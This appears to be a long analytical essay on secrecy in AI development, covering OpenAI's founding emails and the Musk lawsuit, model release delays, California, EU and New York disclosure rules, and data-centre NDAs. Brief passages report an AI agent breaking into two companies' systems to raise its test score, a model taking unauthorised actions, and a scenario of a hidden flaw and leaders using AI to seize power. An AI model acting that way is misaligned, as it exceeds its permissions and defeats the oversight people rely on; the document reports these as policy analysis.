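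Earlier projects support the claim that secrecy weakens safety checks. Google's managers kept most reviewers away from Dragonfly, and Soviet managers did not tell other weapons plants what had gone wrong at Sverdlovsk. It is less certain that more reviewers would find a flaw that an AI was deliberately hiding. Kokotajlo argues that a few dozen rushed insiders are less likely to find one than thousands of people with different ideas and no stake in the launch.

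### If the safety work succeeds

If the small group gets lucky and the AI does exactly what they want, Kokotajlo worries that they could tell it to help them take over the government, and outsiders would not know there was anything to stop.

He doesn't think this requires villains. The leaders may have made reckless decisions and may fear being put on trial if they give up control, so they ask their AI how to avoid that. The White House is a poor check on them if they have already brought the president in as a partner, and he would lack the expertise to judge their safety claims anyway.

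Tegmark's story leads to a similar concentration of power, but the Omega Team seeks it deliberately, while Kokotajlo's leaders could reach it through a series of individually defensible decisions.

Finally, Kokotajlo expects secrecy to fail against Chinese spies and hackers, the people it was meant to keep out, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Secrecy would then mainly keep information from voters, legislators and independent scientists.

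### What he wants companies to disclose

Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the most capable systems can do and to see how their developers make the hard decisions. But he wants to keep terrorists from getting the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy.

He would start by having chief executives say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it even if they can. Voluntary commitments, regulations or executive orders would then make the promise harder to break. For example, a company whose models reached a certain score would have to publish its best internal results on every important measure of capability. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally.

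The company would publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes its systems are not endangering people, and keep it up to date. Employees could criticise it in public without approval. Kokotajlo estimates that all this would put between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower into checking the models. The same small group would still make the decisions, but other people could see them and object.

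### His earlier view

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI would be harmful. He expected announcements to start a race whose winner would be whoever cut the most corners on safety or was most willing to use AI to seize power. The best hope seemed to be that responsible people would build AGI first.

He gives three reasons for changing his mind. Rivals now seem to be racing about as hard as they can, so an announcement would not change their effort much. He had also treated openness as a single choice, when a company can publish test results without publishing weights. And he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power, which he now thinks is likely to tempt even good people.

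The claim about rivals is the easiest to challenge. It is about how hard they try, but a rival already working at full effort can still go faster if it learns which methods work.

### What secrecy could protect

A commenter on the essay raised this problem. American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so some competitors might not find out even though China would. Published results would show those competitors which research was worth copying and help them raise money. Ten thousand outside users would also make it easier to train a cheaper model on the secret model's answers, a technique called distillation.

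Another reader replied that a rule's effect on all companies matters more than the harm it does to one of them. The reader argued that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is happening, while the public can't tell a real warning from hype. Slowing rivals down gains little unless companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind, and whether they do is an open question.

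The first commenter then suggested that the companies that care most about safety may also be the best at keeping secrets, so a disclosure rule could hurt them more than reckless companies. Ideally, information would flow from reckless companies to careful ones and not the other way round, but it is hard to write a law that achieves this. The commenter still thought that more transparency would probably increase spending on safety.

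Misuse is a separate problem. Safety researchers sometimes need a version of a model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so they can test what it can do. Criminals want the same version so they can get help with crimes. Monitoring can catch a customer who asks for help with a biological weapon, but it works less well on researchers whose job includes asking for such help. The commenter suggested limiting how much each researcher could use the model and having people read about one conversation in a thousand. That might work for ten thousand vetted users, though a company would also have to make sure none of them worked for a foreign intelligence service.

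The risk of theft supports a narrower kind of secrecy than Kokotajlo's imagined leaders want. Someone who reads a test score may learn that the model is worth stealing, but they would still need the weights to have the model itself. A company can therefore guard its weights closely and still tell the public what the model can do.

### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had examined the same trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separated openness about code, scientific methods, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because each could have different effects. He thought more openness was mostly good in the short term, but he worried about openness in the period when someone is close to building very advanced AI.

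A developer that is ahead can use some of its lead for safety work. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can run four months of safety tests and still finish first. If it has published its methods and its lead has shrunk to two months, it has to choose between running the tests and finishing first. This argument holds even if the rival was already trying as hard as it could, so Kokotajlo's point about effort does not rebut it.

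Bostrom also modelled such a race mathematically with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much caution to take, which slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the less cautious it has been, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Surprisingly, the danger in the model grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly ahead can't be very cautious without losing its lead, but it might be more careful if it didn't know how capable its rivals were.

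The model leaves out most of what Kokotajlo cares about. Its teams already know how to be safe and only have to decide whether safety is worth the sacrifice, so outside reviewers would have nothing to contribute. It also leaves out a public that might slow everyone down after learning how close the race was.

Bostrom did note in his paper that openness could make it harder for one group to monopolise advanced AI and could bring in outside help on safety. He concluded that openness about safety measures and goals was probably good, while openness about code, science and "possibly" capabilities could make the race more dangerous. Kokotajlo would agree with much of that list. They differ mainly over capabilities, which Bostrom was unsure about and Kokotajlo wants companies to publish. The answer depends on whether a published test score helps a rival more than it helps the people trying to hold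 the company to account, and nobody has measured either effect.

### Would the public accept it if asked?

Another philosopher, Sissela Bok, proposed a test for deception that does not depend on predicting a race. In *Lying* (1978), she asked whether a person could publicly defend a lie to reasonable people, including those it would deceive. She distrusted private conscience because liars tend to exaggerate the good their lies will do and overlook the harm. In *Secrets* (1982), she argued that secrecy needs a stronger justification when the people keeping secrets have power over others.

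The test does not require anyone to reveal the secret, because a society can debate a practice and agree to it in advance without knowing each time someone uses it. One of Bok's examples was the unmarked police car. Drivers can accept that the police use such cars without knowing which ones they are.

An AI company could easily defend a policy of keeping its weights secret, and it could probably defend waiting a few weeks to announce a model while it fixes a dangerous flaw. But it could not publicly defend hiding AGI on the grounds that the public might make it stop, because that justification depends on overriding the people it is supposed to persuade.

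Hiding a capability from competitors is a harder case. Reasonable people who accepted Bostrom's argument might agree to the secrecy if someone independent knew the truth and had the power to intervene. Kokotajlo's warning about the White House suggests that telling only the president and a few of his staff would not be enough.

The Omega Team fails Bok's test because nobody outside the team has agreed to let it run the world. Dath ilan does better, since its citizens know that the Keepers hide dangerous knowledge and broadly accept the practice, much as drivers accept unmarked police cars. But the representatives approved surveillance and limits on technology without hearing the reason, so they could not judge whether the danger justified these measures.

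The Keepers could reply that even asking the public about AGI would have given the secret away. No AI company can use that excuse, because people have been arguing about AGI in public for decades. Chief executives asked to make the promise Kokotajlo wants would face Bok's question directly, and any who refused would have to explain why.

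## Reasons AI companies have given for withholding their work, 2015 to 2026

AI companies were giving reasons for withholding their work long before Kokotajlo asked their chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret. They have cited safety, competition and sometimes money. All of these are real concerns, so it is hard to tell which one determined a given decision. OpenAI is the best-documented case because many of its leaders' private emails and notes became public after Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it in 2024.

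### A promise with an expiry date

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders announced that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. They did not promise to publish everything, but they gave readers good reason to expect an open laboratory.

On 2 January 2016, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, sent his co-founders an email about an article on "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes far more capable very quickly. He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the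 short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", as UPI (2024) reported.

Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that he had never expected the company to give AGI away. The main text of its post ended the quotation just before the clause about recruitment, though OpenAI also shared the full email.

Some critics suspect AI companies of inventing safety concerns to excuse commercial secrecy. Sutskever's email is evidence against that in OpenAI's case, because he raised his concern in private, when the laboratory had nothing to sell. But the email also shows that the public announcement gave only part of the rationale for openness. The announcement presented publishing as a benefit to the world, while Sutskever privately saw it as a way to hire people too and expected it to end. A scientist who turned down a better salary in 2016 to publish freely would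 probably have wanted to know how long that freedom would last.

### "Then it was a lie"

By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought AGI would cost far more than donors would give, and they discussed setting up a business to raise the money. On 20 September Musk told the others either to leave and start something of their own or to continue as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Sam Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman, another founder, sent word that he would like to continue with it too.

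Brockman was also keeping private notes, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (published by FindLaw). In September 2017 he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after talking to Sutskever, he wrote that they "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose.

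He then concluded that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit company without him.

Brockman recorded that they told Musk they wanted to get more results and raise money as a non-profit. After meeting Musk, he wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that perhaps they should "flip to a for profit". In January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a non-profit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground".

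OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer extracts and gave the company's own reading of them. In notes of a September 2017 call, Musk himself talked about moving from a non-profit to an essentially philanthropic "B-corp or C-corp or something". He added that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". OpenAI also argued that the word "committed" in Brockman's notes had a narrow meaning, and that Brockman was trying to avoid telling a lie. Musk's representative had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit by giving Musk two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff. They thought it would be deceptive to accept and then set up a company anyway, so they never accepted.

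The longer extracts support part of this. Just after the line about a lie, Brockman drafted a more honest statement, saying that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. Elsewhere he wrote that they would have preferred the b-corp, but preferred the non-profit to joining Tesla, Musk's car company. At one point in the ruling, the judge shortens the note so that it seems to say any claim of commitment would be a lie. Brockman had written that this depended on what they did three months later.

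But OpenAI also says in its post that the two men's preference "was not a secret" and they had shared their thinking with Musk. This is hard to reconcile with Brockman's prediction that Musk could correctly call them dishonest about it. If they told Musk only that they wanted to raise money as a non-profit, they gave him a true reason for carrying on but left out what they really wanted.

The notes contain much less about the other founders. They describe Altman as having "weakly held views" and being willing to accept either structure if it kept Brockman and Sutskever happy. Sutskever felt they should not push Musk out and should try to make the non-profit work. A private note is good evidence of what its writer was thinking that day but weaker evidence of a plan that several people shared.

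### What the court decided

In her ruling, Gonzalez Rogers had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive, and left the question for trial.

Before the trial, Fortune (2026) called the notes the most damaging single piece of evidence for Musk's case. Brockman testified in May that his share of OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer questioned him about the line on reaching $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The size of the stake is weak evidence of what Brockman expected in 2017, when nobody knew whether OpenAI would survive.

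On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. OpenAI had argued that it never promised to stay a non-profit forever and that Musk sued because he could not control it.

The deadline depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, what OpenAI was doing. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits.

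The jurors answered only questions about timing and did not decide the allegations themselves, as The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form. Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal. The verdict leaves open whether anyone deceived him in 2017, but it implies that he had enough information to sue earlier than he did.

According to the January ruling, Altman told Microsoft in March 2018 about plans for a commercial venture, and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Altman sent Musk an outline of the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, but Musk did not reply to either. OpenAI announced that investors' returns would be capped. The judge found no evidence that Altman told Musk the details of the cap, which was "north of $250 billion", or told him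 that the non-profit had moved substantially all its intellectual property into the new company. Musk, the public and OpenAI's investors could all see that the company existed, but not all of them knew how much of OpenAI it had absorbed.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first withheld a major model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which could write several plausible paragraphs of English. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for spam, impersonation and fake news. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

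Some researchers suspected that the delay was a publicity stunt. It did bring OpenAI a great deal of attention, but the company also released the model in stages and watched what happened, as it had said it would. The delay gave less protection than it seemed to, because two graduate students at Brown University built and released their own copy of the full model in August.

By then OpenAI had another reason to keep models closed. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. The ruling published by FindLaw describes an agreement made with the investment that gave Microsoft the exclusive right to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. The model was evidently not GPT-2, which OpenAI released publicly four months later. But the clause is the clearest documentary evidence in the case of a commercial reason for secrecy, because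 it would have applied even if the model were harmless.

When OpenAI offered GPT-3 in June 2020, it let customers use the model only through its own computers and openly gave revenue as one reason. It said that charging for access would pay for research, that few people could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused it. In September, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that this "does seem like the opposite of open".

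OpenAI became more secretive with GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever then told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly.

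Sutskever therefore gave much the same argument in 2023 as in his 2016 email, but he now put competition before safety. In 2016 he had privately cited safety as the reason to become less open and had not mentioned competition with other companies. By 2023 OpenAI had a valuable product and a large investor. The technical report listed both reasons without weighing them, so a reader who saw only the report could not have told which mattered more.

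### How long models stay inside

Companies rarely say when they finished a model, but a few delays are known well enough to compare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first Claude model for about six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was not sure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences", because Anthropic could arguably have had ChatGPT's success.

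In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians, and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations that could use it to fix their own systems. Anthropic said attackers could use the same skill to break into other people's systems.

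| Model | How long the public waited | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Nine months after the announcement | Spam, impersonation and fake news |
| First Claude | About six months | Doubts about safety, and fear of starting a race |
| GPT-4 | Seven months after training ended | Safety testing and improvement |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Months, by the company's own forecast | The model was an experiment |
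| Claude Mythos Preview | No general release planned when announced | Cyberattacks |

The measured delays all fall within Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months. But they are counted from different starting points, and the list includes only models that companies chose to talk about.

Outsiders also depend on companies to say when they stop work. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of two technology companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Around the start of September Anthropic said that it too had paused training for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some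 AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the paused work was on unreleased models.

The public could not have noticed either pause. A data centre that has stopped training one model may still be running others for customers, so its electricity use may not fall much. The companies had an incentive to disclose the pauses because pausing made them look responsible. They would have had much less reason to announce a decision not to pause.

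Companies have also become more willing to discuss AI that improves itself, although they reveal little about how close they are to it. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as warning of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it. A model built to improve itself may be worth more to its developer kept in-house than sold, because any customer could be a rival trying to catch up.

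### Anthropic slows down

Anthropic has gone further than its rivals in giving safety as a reason to hold back. In June 2026 it proposed a worldwide arrangement for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on treaties about nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that he did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a slowdown or pause would work.

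In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. He also acknowledged that commercial incentives could make companies careless.

Political scientist Dave Karpf agreed with that last point and applied it to Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters and was about to sell shares to the public. He asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei's position creates a conflict of interest, because if every company slows down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead.

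On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced steps that the company would take alone in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects would continue. The company had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

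A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up, so Karpf's concern applies less to these steps than to the plan for everyone. Slowing down may set the company back only modestly, though. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. That is a guess about a complicated process, and it measures the benefit to the world rather than the setback to Anthropic. But it suggests that a six-week delay at one stage can have little effect on the whole schedule.

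Amodei responded to doubts about the company's motives by saying that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" many times to follow its mission. He also said safety helped the business, because many people had joined Anthropic over some responsible practice. He asked new staff to give that reason to the companies they had turned down, which then became much more interested in the practice. He called this a "Race to the Top" and said it worked best if Anthropic was in the lead, although he admitted that being ahead also sped up the field.

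Anthropic uses this rationale internally as well as publicly, and it resembles Sutskever's point about recruitment. Sutskever and Amodei both noticed that a principle attracted talented people. Sutskever told his co-founders privately, while Amodei published it, so applicants to Anthropic can take it into account. Publishing it does not show whether principle or recruitment is the stronger motive. A company that gains good staff by being careful has a selfish reason to be careful, and there is little reason to object to that unless the company stops being careful once it no longer benefits.

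Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs. The internal rationale depends heavily on this claim. Engineers have more reason to help if they believe it, because they can then regard building more powerful models as part of the safety work.

### Three explanations for one decision

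Anthropic's pause on general releases is a useful test because it has not ended yet. Amodei says the reason is safety: the filters are not good enough. Two other explanations would also account for it. The company might want to stop competitors from studying its best models or training cheaper ones on their answers. Or it might lack the computing power to offer an expensive model to millions of people. These explanations lead to different predictions:

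| Main reason | What Anthropic would probably do | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Release soon after the filters pass a test, even if computing power is scarce | Dated test results, and a standard set in advance |
| Competition | Use the models in its own research, and release one if a rival overtakes it | Records of internal use, and rivals' release dates |
| Cost | Release when new data centres open, whatever the state of the filters | Computing contracts, prices and limits on how much customers can use |

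Some evidence doesn't distinguish between the safety and cost explanations. If Anthropic gives a model to fifty trusted customers, that fits both equally well, because fifty customers are few enough to vet and need few chips. A high price is also ambiguous, since it could reflect scarce computing power or what customers will pay.

The 14-day wait is more informative because a company that withheld models mainly to stay ahead would want to use them in its research at once. Even a short wait therefore counts slightly against the competition explanation. But after the wait, Anthropic's researchers can start using a model that other companies cannot buy. If the pause on releases lasts for months, this competitive advantage could become large even if nobody planned it.

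The best evidence would be a standard that Anthropic published before it knew whether its filters would meet it. Suppose it announced that the filters must block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests in a test run by outsiders. If they passed in February and the model was released in March, the safety explanation would look strong, but if the release came in September, when a new data centre opened, cost would be the better explanation. Without such a standard, the company can decide that its filters are good enough whenever release suits it. Its leaders may not notice that they are doing this, since people tend to find convenient conclusions persuasive, as the experiments on self-deception suggest.

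Neither cost nor competition explains well why OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, since the model cost little to run and OpenAI released it in full within the year. Anthropic's reasons for holding back the first Claude are harder to judge, because the public evidence for them is mostly Amodei's own account. Giving up the chance to launch before ChatGPT was a real sacrifice if Anthropic could have served the customers, but a young company might not have had enough computing power.

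### What companies must now disclose

The law requires companies to disclose much less than would be needed to settle these questions. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, but only when they make it available to outsiders.

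A company can keep a model to itself without telling the public that the model exists, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so a few state officials may learn of a risk that the public never hears about. That would be close to what Kokotajlo feared, although the officials are at least outside the company.

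SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a company's models, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This would rule out some cover stories, but companies could still stay silent. The ban would also be difficult to apply to a partial rationale, because a company that cites safety when its main reason is cost has said nothing false about the risk.

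The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models, and presumes that those trained with more than 10^25 calculations carry systemic risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Most of the Act's other duties for such models begin when a company puts one on the European market. An explanatory passage suggests that purely internal use does not count, unless the model is essential to a product that others use or affects people's rights. It is unclear how this applies to a model whose only job is to help design the next product. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules with fines.

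New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Amodei has proposed that the law go further, with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access its employees have. Anthropic has begun working with some. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, encourages similar steps. Embedded evaluators could see an unreleased model and the arguments over whether to release it, so they could answer questions that a quarterly summary leaves open. Their value to the public would depend on what the company let them disclose.

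### Protection for staff who speak

Employees are often the only people who can contradict a company's stated reasons, and contracts have discouraged them from doing so. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and warned them in the paperwork that they could lose their shares if they refused. Kokotajlo was among those who refused. After the press reported the terms, Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped them.

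SB 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. AI developers can't use contracts or punishment to stop them from reporting concerns to the state attorney general, the federal government or a manager with the power to investigate. To be protected, the employees need reasonable grounds to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public or breaking the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it what is being done about the report.

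The limits matter because compartmentation can leave an engineer who trains the model, or an accountant who sees the computing bills, knowing more than a risk assessor about why a company is withholding it. The law does not clearly cover the engineer or the accountant, and it does not protect anyone who goes to a reporter.

Whistleblower protection is broader in the EU. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act. They cover most people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff, and can protect someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

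Neither law helps much when an employee finds that the company's stated reason for secrecy is merely incomplete. If an engineer today found notes like Brockman's, which show a founder privately preferring one thing and telling a donor another, the notes might be evidence of fraud, but not of a catastrophic risk or a breach of the AI Act.

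## Data centres with hidden owners and the search for secret AI sites, 2024 to 2026

People who live beside a new data centre may not know which company is building it, and the officials they ask may have signed contracts that forbid them to say. Developers mostly hide these projects by refusing to discuss them, so they rarely need a false story. Their reasons seem to be commercial, and no public evidence links this secrecy to unreleased models.

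### Code names, shell companies and signatures

The process usually begins when a developer that is still comparing sites approaches a town's economic development office and asks officials to keep its plans confidential (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*).

Type Investigations (2026), working with a regional newsroom, obtained records showing that at least 50 public officials in Louisiana had signed NDAs with the state's development agency since Governor Jeff Landry took office in early 2024. No elected official had signed one in the previous governor's last four years. The agreements forbid officials to name the company or reveal anything about its project. Each project gets a code name, such as "Project Gondor". For larger projects, companies often require their own NDAs as well. Meta required one from everyone who joined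 the talks on its Hyperion data centre.

Some state legislators signed NDAs that cover all the agency's projects, and many of them sit on committees that handle bills affecting those projects. When reporters asked the agency's head, Susan Bourgeois, about "Project Lighthouse" and "Project Starfire", she said that NDAs barred her from answering even when she knew the answer. The CIA had given a similar reply about the Glomar Explorer.

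A developer can also negotiate through a shell company, which has little business of its own and an unfamiliar name. Noël says in *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, a paper from the campaign group Public Citizen, that Elon Musk's company xAI did this in Memphis, Tennessee, and that residents learned of its data centre only weeks before it began operating.

The code name limits what an overheard conversation can reveal, and the shell company keeps the real developer's name out of land and permit records. The NDA bars people who know how the two are connected from disclosing it.

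### Project Lightning

Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), an NPR story, describes how a 300-acre data centre came to be built near Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people in Rapides Parish, central Louisiana.

The developer, Applied Digital of Dallas, signed NDAs with members of Bourgeois's state agency in December 2024. Residents began to hear rumours about the project in late 2025. Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy, said that when they asked about it, officials either said nothing or told them the details were confidential.

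In January 2026 the company signed more NDAs, this time with every member of the state-created local board that was negotiating the deal. The parish assessor and at least five state senators also signed NDAs. The contracts used the names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel" for the project.

The board approved the deal on 23 April, in a public meeting with little discussion. The state announced it in May, about 17 months after the first NDAs. The site, now called Delta Forge 1, will cost $3.6 billion and draw 300 megawatts in its first phase. That is enough power to run more than 200,000 H100 chips.

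Residents could finally question the developer and the board at a town hall meeting in June. Officials and company representatives said an outside environmental study had found the effects would be negligible, but they would not release it. The audience booed, and some shouted, "They signed an NDA!"

The two sides then gave different accounts of who was responsible for the secrecy. Ralph Hennessy, the board's executive director, told NPR that Applied Digital had required the NDAs. Wes Cummins, the company's chief executive, said it generally let local officials decide how to involve the public. Both statements may be accurate, but officials had little room to do so once they had signed NDAs that prohibited them from releasing information.

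Officials hid the project's existence and sponsor from the people of Boyce until the decision was final, then announced its purpose openly. Nobody lied to residents about what the site was for. The omission still mattered by the test of whether the missing information would have changed what people did, because residents could have spoken against the deal before the vote.

### Twenty-five of thirty-one

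The best count of these nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) comes from Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* cites research by Eric Bonds, an environmental sociologist, and Viktor Newby, which found that 25 of 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had an NDA. Michigan Public describes the 31 as projects, but Noël also says they were localities. A county with ten data centres and one NDA counts the same as a county that signed an NDA for every site, so the figure shows that most of these local governments have signed NDAs, but not what share of projects the agreements cover.

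Counts from other states are smaller or less precise. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026), NDAs kept four of Wisconsin's seven major projects quiet. By August 2026, reporters had found at least 54 NDAs signed by elected officials in Louisiana, but some covered other kinds of project, such as a steel mill and a golf tournament. A North Dakota senator told News From The States that there was evidence of only one data centre NDA in the state.

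### Why developers want silence

Developers want to keep commercial information from competitors and sellers. A landowner who knew that Amazon was the buyer could ask for more money. Saxena reports that developers also want to hide who might rent space in the building, how they would pay for it, and engineering designs that may contain trade secrets. Bourgeois told Type Investigations that a company comparing several states does not want one state to learn what another is offering.

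Cummins said his main reason for the NDA was securities law. Applied Digital is publicly traded, so plans for a new campus can be inside information, and a parish official who heard about the plans and then bought shares could break the law without realising it. Cummins said that most of the officials he dealt with did not understand these rules, and that the NDA protected them.

This is a real legal problem, but it lasts only until the company announces the project. Land prices also stop being a reason for secrecy once the company has bought the land. Neither reason explains why the Boyce environmental study was still secret in June, although the study may have contained commercial details.

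Bourgeois also argued that NDAs make the state "more forthcoming", because companies are willing to let more officials into the talks early. That may be true for officials, but an NDA in effect lets a mayor learn about a project while keeping it secret from voters. Annie Harala, who chairs a county board in Minnesota, told the Minnesota Star Tribune that she signed an NDA to learn more about a proposed project in a region where it can be hard to do business.

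### What residents object to

The most common complaint is that residents find out too late. Aubree Derksen, who lives in Pine Island, Minnesota, told the state House of Representatives that residents had four months between learning of a data centre and the city's approval, while the city and the developer had more than two years. By the time residents hear of a deal, officials may already have negotiated its tax breaks.

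Bourgeois answered that a community that doesn't want a data centre should write that into its zoning rules before anyone proposes one. Bruce Hamilton, a law professor at Tulane University, replied that residents can't be expected to legislate in advance against every kind of building, particularly for an industry this new. An NDA also hides a developer's arrival, which is the best reason for residents to start changing the rules.

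A second objection is that secrecy costs the public money. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, traces the aggressive use of NDAs to Amazon's 2018 contest for a second headquarters, in which every competing city and state had to sign one. Suppose a company is choosing between two counties, and the first offers a tax break worth $50 million. If the second knew this, it could offer $51 million. But if only the company sees both offers, the second county may fear that the first has offered $80 million, and offer $90 million.

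Residents also object that NDAs leave them with nobody to ask. In November 2025 Abigail Whittington of Shreveport, in northwest Louisiana, asked her mayor, state senators and state representatives about a rumoured data centre. All had signed NDAs, and none gave her an answer. In February 2026 she learned that Amazon was building a $12 billion project there. Danny McCormick, a Republican state representative from the same parish, had not known either. He said nobody had asked him to sign an NDA, probably "because they know my feelings on it". If he is right, officials kept a likely opponent uninformed, as Google's managers did with Dragonfly.

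West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, is getting a $10 billion data centre without any NDAs. Its government posted the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the signed deal on its website. The parish president, Kenny Havard, thinks NDAs are needed only when a company shares proprietary information. The project shows that a large data centre can go ahead without NDAs, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many companies would avoid a state that banned them, and officials who support NDAs have not produced a figure either.

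These secrets are easier to keep during negotiations than afterwards. At the conference Saxena covered, Stacie McDonald, who helps developers communicate with residents, said that construction workers soon tell the whole town, which makes a data centre "the worst kept secret ever".

### What the states have done

By 21 August 2026, lawmakers in more than a dozen states had proposed limits on these NDAs, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a bill, according to Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026). Business groups had strongly opposed the bills.

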